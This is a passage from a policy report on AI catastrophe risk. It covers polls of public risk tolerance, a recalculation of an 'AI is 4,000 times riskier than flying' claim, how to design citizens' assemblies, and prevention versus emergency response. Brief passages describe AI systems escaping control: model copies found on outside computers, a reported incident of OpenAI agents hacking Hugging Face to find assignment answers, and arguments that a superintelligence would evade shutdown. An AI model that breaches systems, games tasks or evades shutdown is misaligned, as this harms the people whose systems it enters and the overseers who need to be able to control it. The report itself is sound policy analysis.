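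Noetel has a declared interest in the subject. In *Michael Noetel*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, he describes himself as chair and director of Effective Altruism Australia and calls AI the most likely existential risk of the coming century. He uses the survey to argue for compulsory safety testing and independent audits. His interest is a reason to check the most striking number in his article, though not to doubt the percentages.

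### Whether AI is "4,000 times" riskier than flying

Noetel puts the risk of death in commercial aviation at 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. He writes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier according to expert assessments, and 30,000 times riskier according to AI experts' estimates. He compares the lower figure to five Boeing Dreamliners crashing every day.

His article gives the result without the working, but the medians from the 2022 forecasting tournament reproduce both numbers. The superforecasters' medians for 2100 were 0.38% for extinction and 2.13% for any AI catastrophe, which leaves 1.75% for a catastrophe short of extinction. With a world population of 8 billion, the calculation runs as follows:

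- Extinction: 0.38% × 8 billion = 30.4 million expected deaths.
- Lesser catastrophe: 1.75% × 800 million = 14 million expected deaths.
- Total: 44.4 million, or about 592,000 a year over 75 years.
- Ratio to aviation: 592,000 ÷ 150 ≈ 3,900.

The same steps with the AI experts' medians, 3% and 12%, give a ratio of about 28,000.

More than two-thirds of the superforecasters' total comes from the extinction estimate, which has the least evidence behind it. The table shows how the ratio changes without that estimate, and over a shorter period.

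| Estimates from 2022 | Expected deaths a year | Ratio to aviation | Share from extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, to 2100 | 592,000 | 3,900 | 68% |
| Superforecasters, to 2100, leaving out extinction | 187,000 | 1,200 | None |
| AI experts, to 2100 | 4.2 million | 28,000 | 77% |
| Superforecasters, to 2030 | 10,900 | 70 | 9% |
| AI experts, to 2030 | 530,000 | 3,500 | 38% |

The rows for 2030 matter because Noetel describes the danger as one that Australians "currently face". The superforecasters expected most of the risk to come later. Their estimates for the period to 2030 imply that AI is about 70 times as deadly as aviation, so the daily Dreamliner comparison depends on averaging the risk over the century. The AI experts thought the danger was closer, so their ratio of AI to aviation deaths falls less when only the period to 2030 is counted.

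Some of the assumptions make the ratio too low. Every lesser catastrophe counts as exactly 800 million deaths, the minimum the tournament allowed. If such catastrophes killed 30% of humanity on average, the superforecasters' ratio would be about 6,400.

Other assumptions can be challenged in either direction. Airlines' safety standards apply to each flight, while the comparison uses total deaths a year, which would double if people flew twice as much. The superforecasters' figures amount to a risk of about 1 in 13,500 a year for one person. That is 1,100 times the risk from flying for someone who takes two flights a year, and about 20 times the risk for someone who flies twice a week. It also falls between the two British nuclear limits.

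The comparison with crashing planes also wrongly suggests a steady loss. The superforecasters' estimates imply nearly a 98% chance of no AI catastrophe by 2100, and a small chance of deaths on a scale that aviation could never cause. Many people would consider a small chance of everyone dying at once worse than the same average number of deaths spread over decades. Passengers also choose to fly, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill people who had never used the technology. Both points favour a stricter standard for AI. However, commercial aviation reached its present safety record only after decades of crashes and investigations, and requiring that record in 1930 would have grounded every airline.

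These caveats don't change the direction of the comparison. For AI to match aviation's toll, the chance of extinction by 2100 would have to be below about 1 in 700,000, even if no lesser catastrophe were possible. The sceptical group in the tournament's follow-up gave 0.12% for an existential catastrophe, more than 800 times higher. A planner can reasonably say that, by informed sceptics' estimates, AI falls well outside aviation's standard. The factor of 4,000 depends too heavily on one small, disputed percentage to serve as a measurement.

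The gap between the public's safety standard and forecasters' risk estimates does not show that Australians believe AI falls short of that standard, because someone can demand that AI be as safe as an airliner and assume that it already is. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), a text-message survey of 3,543 adults in October 2025, found that only 25% thought AI posed a risk of human extinction within twenty years.

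### American polls in 2026

American surveys have mostly asked about policies. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) asked 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June to choose between pairs of policies. They preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

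The institute wrote the questions itself, and some of them favored its position. The option for standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and preventing AI from evading human control. The option for no regulation made users responsible for illegal activity, which is not the strongest argument against regulation. Support was highest when voters were asked to agree or disagree with a statement, a format that tends to attract agreement. For instance, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, though the question did not mention how it would work or what it would cost. Similarly, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control is serious and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it, but voters who accepted only one of those claims had no way to say so.

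Respondents came from online panels that people volunteer to join. In 2023, the institute paid the polling firm YouGov to repeat some of its questions and got similar results. This is reassuring about the panel, but YouGov used identical wording, so the comparison would not have revealed a leading question. Researchers can avoid relying on volunteers by recruiting a panel at random, as the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) did for two surveys on AI.

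Independent pollsters have found similar support for standards. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. This is better evidence than any single item in the AI Policy Institute's survey, because the question included a trade-off and the university that asked it had no stake in the answer. The poll also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. More people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%).

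Support for halting advanced AI development until it is safe is much less stable and differs widely across four survey questions. The earliest question comes from a Future of Life Institute survey (2025).

| Survey | What respondents could choose | Support for stopping until AI is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | An immediate pause, judged by itself | Just under two-thirds |
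| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A ban or no regulation | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | One of four speeds of development | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A ban or mandatory standards | 21% |

The surveys differ in wording and date, so the answer options explain only part of the spread in results. But the two AI Policy Institute results come from the same respondents over the same two days. Many voters seem to support a ban when it is the only protection offered, but not when they can choose standards instead. In the Quinnipiac poll, slowing down was the most popular choice, at 47%, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported the same preference for slowing over stopping that month.

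A campaigner for a ban could accurately quote 63%, and an opponent could accurately quote 21%. The AI Policy Institute gives a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points, but this is not an adequate warning because it covers only random sampling error. Support for a ban on local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from centres with no AI rules to centres with safeguards.

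### Small probabilities and hypothetical choices

Polls are least reliable at the low probabilities that matter most here. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,407 American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean was 26%, the median was 15% and the most common answer was about 1%. In a survey a couple of months earlier, the organisation had offered a scale in words, and an estimated 66% of Americans chose "not at all likely". Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much between the two surveys. The researchers warned that people who answer in percentages may not grasp what those percentages imply, and that the answers could depend heavily on the response options.

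This undermines any attempt to read a tolerable risk directly from a survey. If a person might express the same belief as 1%, 15% or "not at all likely", their refusal to accept a 1% risk may mean only that they refuse to accept a catastrophe. Safety regulators set limits below 0.05%, but most people have no experience of telling even 0.5% from 0.05%, and Sunstein's arsenic experiment found that people respond only weakly to a tenfold difference in risk.

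Researchers could test this cheaply by giving randomly assigned groups different numbers. One group would consider a ten-year delay that cuts the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and another a ten-year delay that cuts it from 0.05% to 0.005%. If 80% of each group accepted the delay, the answers would reflect a general preference for safety, and nobody should use them to set a limit.

Every trade-off in these surveys is also hypothetical. Respondents who support a ten-year delay do not have to give up a medical treatment or a pay rise to get it. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at the American magazine The Argument, compares AI to abortion. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but did not show how badly it would hurt the Republican Party until the Supreme Court ended that right. Opinion on AI could shift as sharply after an accident, or after a delay whose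 effects people felt.

A political gap has opened in Americans' concern about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in the latest figures. The AI Policy Institute found little difference between the parties on safety rules, but that agreement may not last if worry about AI becomes part of people's political identity.

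The gap between concern and priority that Coleman and colleagues found also appears in 2026 polls. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from May and June. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and still ranked other issues higher. They may feel that nobody can prevent it, or they may have said "likely" without believing it the way they believe rents will rise. Either way, a minister who cited the 73% to justify moving money from hospitals to AI preparedness would probably face more opposition than they expected.

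### What planners can take from polls

Large majorities want binding safety rules for advanced AI, even when the survey question mentions slower progress, and few people trust the companies to set those rules. These findings hold across countries, sponsors and question wordings. A government would therefore be acting against public opinion if it proposed to leave safety to developers, and would have considerable support, at least at first, if it accepted some delay for safety.

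Pollsters can also track change by repeating the same question to similar samples, and they can find out which groups disagree. The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Younger voters would live longer with the effects of a catastrophe or a delay, so planners should want to know why they differ.

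No existing poll supports a numerical limit on the risk of an AI catastrophe. To base one on public opinion, planners would need to ask people who understand the difference between 1% and 0.01%, have heard why experts dispute both the risk and the value of delay, and have had to choose between safety and something else they want. A questionnaire that takes a few minutes doesn't give respondents time for any of this. Some researchers and governments therefore bring smaller groups together for days of study and debate, or use deliberative polls, which survey a random sample before and after its members discuss an issue. These methods cost far more per person and involve far fewer people, and organisers can bias the results through their choice of speakers and briefing papers, as pollsters can through the wording of their questions.

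## Running a citizens' deliberation on catastrophic AI risk

Governments and other organisations have held more than 1,000 citizens' assemblies and similar exercises, according to DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* The value of holding one on AI catastrophes depends heavily on what the organisers ask, because people chosen by lottery are well placed to answer only some questions about a disaster.

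### Four tasks for an assembly

In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) separates four tasks that people often treat as one: setting values and acceptable risk, diagnosing a technical incident, choosing an emergency response, and reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately.

An assembly is well suited to deciding questions about values. Members might decide whether an irreversible harm deserves a stricter limit than a recoverable one of the same size, or how long they would wait for new medicines in return for safer AI. These questions don't need immediate answers, so the assembly's slow pace does no damage.

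A citizens' panel is poorly suited to diagnosing an AI incident. If a company finds copies of its model running on computers it does not control, someone has to work out within hours how they got there and whether there are more. Forty people picked at random cannot interpret the server logs, and showing them the logs might reveal the weakness that let the model out.

Choosing an emergency response is harder to assign to one group, because it needs both speed and public consent. Xiyue proposes that an assembly help set the limits in advance. Members might agree that officials may order a data centre to cut off a customer if two independent technical teams advise it, that the order lapses after 72 hours unless a judge extends it, and that officials must publish their reasons within a month. During an emergency, officials then only have to decide whether the conditions hold. If they wrote their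 own limits during the crisis, they would likely make them looser.

An assembly is well suited to reviewing officials' conduct afterwards, for the same reasons that it is suited to setting values. Investigators should establish the facts first, because that is again a matter of diagnosis. Members should also learn what officials knew at each stage before they learn the outcome. Otherwise, they may condemn a sensible shutdown because the threat proved false. It would be better to choose new members by lottery than to recall the people who wrote the limits, because they would be judging their own rules.

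### Writing the question

An authority that wants members to address catastrophic AI risk has to ask about it specifically, because members given a broad question may discuss something else. In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, to discuss AI in general. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 63% of the 734 people who answered a survey beforehand were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. Yet none of the assembly's 20 proposals dealt with catastrophe. Members may simply have found jobs, copyright and education more pressing.

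A usable question might read: "Some experts expect AI systems more capable than today's to bring large benefits, such as new medicines. Some experts think these systems could cause a disaster that kills at least 10,000 people in this country. Experts disagree about how likely each outcome is. What chance of such a disaster over the next ten years, if any, should the government accept in return for the benefits? What should it require of companies that build these systems?"

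Small changes in wording would bias the question. Without "if any", it would imply that some risk must be acceptable. If it began with a child waiting for a cure, delay would look cruel, and if it mentioned the end of humanity instead of 10,000 deaths, many members would refuse to name any number. "How should the government protect the public from dangerous AI?" assumes that the danger is real and that protection works. The time period also matters, because 1% over ten years sounds worse than 1 in 1,000 a year, although they are almost the same risk.

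Support for a ban on advanced AI varied widely between polls that offered different answer options, so organisers should test two versions of their question on a few hundred people before the assembly meets. They can also ask two experts to approve the final wording, one who fears a catastrophe and one who thinks that fear is misplaced.

### Choosing a format

*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) notes that deliberations go by many names, which suggest different sizes, lengths and kinds of question. Three formats matter most here. Members of a citizens' assembly write recommendations together. Participants in a deliberative poll answer privately and need not agree. In an online process, people submit opinions, vote on one another's statements or talk to an AI interviewer, sometimes without meeting anyone else.

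| | Citizens' assembly | Deliberative poll | Online process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical size | 40 to 150 | 200 to several thousand | Hundreds to tens of thousands |
| Time for each participant | Several days, often over months | One to three days, or a few online sessions | Minutes to a day |
| Product | Recommendations with reasons | Percentages before and after, beside a control group's | Common themes and widely supported statements |
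| Use for catastrophic risk | Drafting limits and conditions | Measuring whether informed people accept a stated risk | Finding concerns that the organisers missed |
| Main weakness | Too few people for precise percentages | Participants cannot rewrite the options | Often little discussion, and many volunteers |

The size of an assembly limits what anyone can conclude from its vote. If 60% of a 40-person assembly backs a proposal, sampling error alone means that support in an equally well-informed population could be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. With 500 people, the range is about 56% to 64%. The reasons an assembly gives and the conditions it attaches to its support are therefore more valuable than its vote totals.

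A control group shows how much of a change in opinion came from the deliberation. If support for a strict limit rises by 12 percentage points among participants and by 5 among people who answered the same questionnaires without taking part, the deliberation accounts for about 7 points. The other 5 probably came from the news or from answering the questions twice.

Assemblies are expensive. France's 2019–20 climate convention had a budget of more than €5 million for 150 members, or over €30,000 each. A government with enough money could combine the formats by collecting concerns online, asking an assembly to turn them into options and putting those options to a deliberative poll. If money is short, it would be better to run a single format properly.

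### The mandate

Before inviting participants, the commissioning body should say what it will do with their recommendations. It could promise to consider them, to answer each one in writing by a fixed date, or to put them to a vote in parliament. A stronger promise leaves ministers less freedom but makes it easier to ask people to give up their weekends.

EPFL's organisers could not make such a promise. A university commissioned the assembly, and its members presented their proposals "in the hope that they will be well received". Politicians were free to ignore the report. At this stage, it is a warning sign if nobody can name the official who has to reply.

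The mandate should also state what is already settled. If a government has ruled out a ban on advanced AI, members should learn this on the first morning and be free to criticise the decision.

### The lottery

Organisers usually hold the lottery in two stages. They first invite a random sample of the population, then draw members from those who volunteer, using quotas or weights to make the group resemble the population (stratification).

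In the Swiss assembly, stratification corrected for education better than for political views. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses. About 10% of those invited answered the questionnaire, and 177, or 2.5%, were willing and able to attend for four days. People with a university-level education made up 44% of all respondents and 49% of the volunteers, and a weighted draw reduced their share to 37.5% in the assembly. People on the political right made up 11% of respondents, 7% of volunteers and 8% of members, or three people.

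Weighting cannot make up for the absence of the 97.5% who never volunteered, who may differ from volunteers in ways that nobody measured. For a deliberation on catastrophe, the obvious danger is that frightened people volunteer more often. Organisers can ask about AI risk in the invitation survey and use the answers as another criterion in the draw. They should also pay members and cover travel and childcare, or people with irregular work will stay away. French organisers based their allowance on the one for jurors. The selection has gone wrong if members' opinions on the first day are already far from those in the survey.

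### Briefing by experts who disagree

The briefing is the easiest place to bias a deliberation. The Program for Public Consultation (2024), which surveys Americans on policy after briefing them, has a procedure worth copying. Respondents read a short briefing on the options and judge strongly worded arguments for and against each one before making a recommendation. Experts on each side review the whole text beforehand to check that it is accurate and contains their best arguments, and the researchers revise it in response. The researchers also use a readability test to check that someone with a high school education can follow it.

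The speakers should include someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century well below 1% and someone who puts it above 10%. A third should argue that the subject distracts from present harms. Members also need to be able to call their own witnesses. This takes longer than a single lecture because members need time to work out exactly where the experts disagree.

The Swiss assembly heard from fewer speakers. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, which organised and part-funded the event, gave the main introduction and spoke again on the second day. Members also heard from two members of parliament and a representative of the Swiss organisation CH++. In the exit survey, they rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and their view of AI became more favourable on average. They also proposed lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient.

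None of this shows that anyone steered the members, since public funding for universities is a fairly ordinary idea. But the neutrality ratings do not rule it out, because members cannot notice that an argument is missing if they have never heard it, whereas an outside reviewer who knows the field could.

### Discussion and decision

Good facilitation mostly means helping quiet members speak and keeping talkative ones from dominating. In Lausanne, members agreed rules on speaking time and confidentiality, did an exercise about unequal influence, and worked in small groups before meeting as a full group. Organisers should check how evenly members share the speaking time and whether members recognise their own arguments in the summaries.

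An AI system can facilitate many small groups at once and at low cost. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*, an account of a July 2026 workshop in Seoul, records a warning that an AI moderator gains power over the result because it selects the questions and controls what is remembered and passed on. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* cites an Economist investigation which found that 25 leading models often expressed values more extreme than those of the average person in 88 countries. As a precaution, Team Mirai, a Japanese political party that collects policy ideas through a chatbot, accepts the AI's summary only after the citizen has confirmed it. Letting a company's model chair a discussion about how strictly to regulate that company is also a conflict of interest.

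The decision rule should depend on the task. Members drafting limits on emergency powers can aim for broad agreement and vote on any points still in dispute. *From Clicks to Consensus* reports that groups of this kind typically reach high rates of agreement, which may mean that members found common ground or that dissenters gave up. A secret ballot at the end and a minority statement both help to distinguish these cases.

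If members choose a number, the method of combining their answers matters a great deal. Suppose five people are asked for the highest annual risk they would accept and answer 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The median is 1 in 10,000, but the mean is about 1 in 50, almost entirely because of the person who answered 1 in 10. The median is the better summary, provided the report also gives the full spread. Members who dislike naming numbers can instead rate described options. The Program for Public Consultation uses a scale from 0 to 10 on which 5 means "just tolerable", which is close to what a safety regulator wants to know.

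### Publication and reply

The organisers should publish the question, briefing, speakers' names, votes and dissenting views along with the recommendations. EPFL's report prints the proposals exactly as members approved them, after the text was edited on a large screen in front of everyone. Keeping the approved wording prevents later editing from changing what members meant.

The authority should reply to each recommendation, saying whether it accepts, changes or rejects it, and why. Bringing the members back a year later to judge what has happened costs little compared with the original event. A government that says it has accepted most of the recommendations, without saying how it has changed them, is probably hiding something.

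### What deliberations on AI have covered

The most rigorous designs are the deliberative polls run by Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports on an October 2025 poll of 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Participants discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions about matters such as jobs, healthcare and housing, so the poll did not address catastrophe. The sample sizes also limit what the poll could detect. Even if deliberation had no effect, the final answers of the national group and its controls could differ by about 9 percentage points by chance, and those of the Colorado groups by about 18.

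A month later, the laboratory held a forum on AI agents with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people from the United States and India took part online, using a briefing vetted by outside academics and non-profits. They discussed everyday risks, such as a bad purchase or a leaked record. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones, but became open to this if the agent protected their privacy or had to ask before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask about cultural norms instead of assuming them.

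Meta had already worked with Stanford on larger exercises. In 2022, nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a later forum on chatbots with 1,545 participants in four countries and a control group of 1,108.

Other organisers have used online methods. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, recounts that in 2024 the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do about fraudulent deepfake advertisements, then selected 447 people to match the population. They deliberated in groups of ten with an AI facilitator, and an idea went forward only if its supporter could persuade the other nine. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and judge principles for an AI model, then trained a model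 on the results. Landemore reports that this model was less biased in some areas than Anthropic's standard version.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) is the exercise closest to this subject. It set out to learn which AI risks the public considers most important. According to a transcript published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, the project and OpenAI sent the first survey to 1,000 Americans. Participants rejected a "Wild West" without regulation, worried about misuse, and wanted society to avoid relying too much on technology nobody understands. They cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. This suggests that some people asked to rank dangers would rather say who should manage them. The finding does not show how much catastrophic risk participants would accept.

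The more recent European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience, which held its final session on 21 November 2026, dealt with preparedness but only partly with technology. AiSeek's *Citizens’ panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026) reports that about 150 people produced the recommendations over three months and discussed preparing for crises, among other topics. The European Commission says it will use the recommendations in its work. Demand for public deliberation focused on AI may be growing, as a University of Edinburgh report in June 2026 urged the Scottish and British governments to consider a citizens' assembly on AI.

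These methods have worked with hundreds or thousands of people on technical aspects of AI, but the exercises did not ask members to set a tolerable probability of catastrophe or to write limits for emergency powers. The first organizers to try this should expect to redesign the briefing, because people can check a claim about chatbots against their own experience but have no similar experience of losing control of AI.

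### A global assembly on the pace of AI

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes the most ambitious use of an assembly. Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore and Tang wrote it in September, shortly after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that the industry should moderate its pace. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for moderating the pace.

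Landemore and Tang see two linked races, one between companies and one between the United States and China. American companies and officials argue against binding rules on the ground that China would win if America slowed down, so the race between countries gives the companies their best excuse. Landemore and Tang compare these races to a stag hunt, whereas many people describe them as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, the hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and the others then go hungry. All of them prefer the stag, and they leave only if they stop trusting the rest.

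Suppose, for illustration, that a country values a shared slowdown at 4, racing at 3 whatever its rival does, and slowing down alone at 0. If p is the probability that the rival will also slow down, slowing down has an expected value of 4p and racing is worth 3, so the country should slow down when p is above 75%. Good enough evidence that p is above this threshold will persuade the country to slow down without anyone forcing it.

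Trust is harder to maintain in a larger group. If six companies each have a 95% chance of keeping their word, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all six keep it is 74% (0.95^6), which is just too low for a player with these values.

The argument fails if a government wants the lead more than it wants a shared slowdown. If the value of racing while the rival slows down is 5 instead of 3, racing is the better choice even when the rival is certain to slow down. President Trump appeared to have this preference in September 2026, when he told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). The argument therefore depends largely on whether leaders believe that a race could end in disaster for the winner too. Landemore and Tang assume that they do, or would if they thought about it.

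Landemore and Tang argue that reassurance requires verification and a witness that all sides find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators the kind of access that company employees have. But the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds, so a rival government has little reason to trust the findings. Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both companies and governments.

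A group like this could credibly set a common limit on risk, since its members would not own shares in any AI company or be running for election. It could not find out on its own whether a laboratory is secretly training a larger model. That is closer to Xiyue's diagnostic task and would require inspectors with access to data centres in both countries. Each government would also have to believe that the other had not interfered with the lottery or pressured its own citizens.

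Landemore also has a faster, three-tier plan. AI companies would first use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people and produce a draft global constitution for AI within months. People would then correct the draft through online discussions with each other. Finally, national assemblies and referendums would feed into a global assembly, convened by the United Nations, which could ratify or replace the draft. She concedes that chatbot users do not represent humanity and that a first draft would have limited legitimacy.

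*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) made an early case for a global assembly. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) described one already being set up, with an initial focus on climate. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World’s “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* (2026) calls for a permanent body whose members would serve several hours a week for no more than two or three years. A permanent body could respond to new developments, but its members would gradually become insiders, and lobbyists would learn who they were.

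### The Citizens' Track campaign

A coalition called Citizens' Track wants to connect many local deliberations to international decisions. Its white paper came out on 6 July 2026, as the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) lists the white paper's authors as coming from the university, the campaign group Connected by Data, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Iswe Foundation.

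The campaign's central request is for "docking points", which Davies describes in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* as places in international bodies where leaders would hear and respond to evidence from deliberations around the world. The campaign also asks funders to pay for community assemblies, and asks organisers to share good briefing material. Connected by Data's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) suggests that the UN's scientific panel should address gaps in the evidence on public attitudes. In September, Citizens' Track on AI held workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

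The campaign's concerns include safety, human rights and sustainable development, but it does not focus on catastrophe. A docking point would still be useful if several countries held assemblies on tolerable AI risk, because it would make someone responsible for comparing their answers. Local groups that choose their own questions may never discuss catastrophe, as happened in Lausanne.

### Objections to deliberation

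Assemblies are slow compared with AI development. France's convention took nine months, and a judgement about a particular model could be out of date before members finished writing it. This delay matters most if an assembly has to approve each new system. A judgement about how much risk to accept for what benefit should last much longer, because it does not depend on which model is newest. Limits on emergency powers have to be set before an emergency in any case.

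A more troubling complaint is that whoever chooses the experts determines the panel's conclusions. Including experts with opposing views and using outside reviewers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since somebody has to choose them too. Organisers could test for it by running two panels on the same question, with different speakers chosen to the same standard. If the panels reach similar conclusions, the choice of speakers probably mattered little. If they don't, it may have affected the result, which is important for the authority to know.

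Some of the relevant information is secret, either because it would help an attacker or because a company or intelligence agency owns it. Members rarely need the dangerous details; they can decide how much protection they want against an engineered disease without knowing how to make one. Secrecy is a bigger problem when it hides how likely a catastrophe is, for example if a government privately knows that safeguards are failing. A few reviewers with security clearance could check the public briefing against the classified evidence and say whether it is misleading. Members would then have to trust the reviewers, which is not ideal, but the rest of the public relies on parliamentary intelligence committees in the same way.

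Assemblies also cannot bind companies or states. Landemore accepts this and compares a global AI constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments and campaigners have invoked for decades. She thinks countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint research and favourable deals on chips, but that would require the countries that control the chips to join first.

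The companies' record gives little reason to rely on their goodwill. In 2023, OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to try out ways of gathering public input. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never came close to what the company's reach could support. In January 2026, after the experiment with 1,000 Americans, Anthropic published a new constitution for its models that a small internal team had written with advice from the model and some outside experts. Participants at the Seoul workshop voted on 33 statements and agreed most widely that most current AI tools for cooperation will fail once they meet real political incentives. A national assembly has a better chance of succeeding because a parliament can turn its recommendations into law. Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, concludes from three American cases that people are willing to accept the outcomes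 of deliberative bodies, but raises concerns about how representative and accountable these bodies are.

Governments can still ignore the result, and the French climate convention is the best-known example. President Macron asked 150 people chosen by lottery how to cut emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030 in a socially just way. He promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. They delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron rejected three almost immediately, and ministers and parliament weakened many others. For example, members proposed banning domestic flights where a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half. A planned referendum on adding the environment to the constitution never took place because the two chambers of parliament could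 not agree on the wording. In early 2021, members gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10.

The convention did influence the law, as it led to a ban on short flights, though a weakened one. But Macron had promised more than he could deliver, since a president cannot commit parliament to pass 149 measures unchanged. Ireland did better with a narrower task. An assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country replace its constitutional ban on abortion, a parliamentary committee examined the recommendation, and two-thirds of voters approved the change in a referendum the following year. A government that wants to use a deliberation on AI catastrophe should therefore ask about something it can decide itself, such as the conditions for cutting off a data centre customer, and promise only a reasoned answer by a certain date.

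## Dividing effort between prevention, emergency response and general resilience

A government with a fixed budget for AI catastrophes has to divide it between stopping a crisis from starting, containing one that has started, and helping society withstand shocks of any kind. Political attention is limited too, so a parliament that spends a year debating a ban on advanced AI may have no time left for a law on backup power. People disagree about how to divide the effort largely because they disagree about whether anyone could contain a serious AI crisis.

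### The case for prevention first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think no emergency response would work against an AI system far more capable than people. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the book's website, they argue that once a rogue superintelligence exists, "humanity has essentially already lost". They expect such a system to avoid the clumsy mistakes that would give people time to shut it down. If they are right, money spent on improving emergency plans for this scenario would be wasted.

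Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a smaller disaster would make governments act. Researchers still debate whether a laboratory leak started the COVID-19 pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the mere possibility should have led governments to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but such research went on largely as before. They suggest that after an AI-aided attack, companies might say the world needs even more capable AI to defend itself.

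Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to prepare politically for warnings. They want officials who already understand the danger and could use a minor disaster to push through a ban. As a precedent, they cite the way some American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the September 2001 attacks as an excuse, although the attackers had operated mainly from Afghanistan.

A review in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, whether a system with other goals would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. If a hostile system might lose, emergency response has some value.

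The value of emergency response depends heavily on speed, as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows. The agents hacked Hugging Face to find answers to an assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. A system trying to spread, rather than to find answers, could do a great deal in that time.

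### Proposals for a pause or a ban

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out what a ban might look like in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, but people would keep access to current, safe applications. Verification is a key part of the plan because the countries do not trust each other. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

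In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to a summary from Sanders' office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements to stop other countries from building superintelligence.

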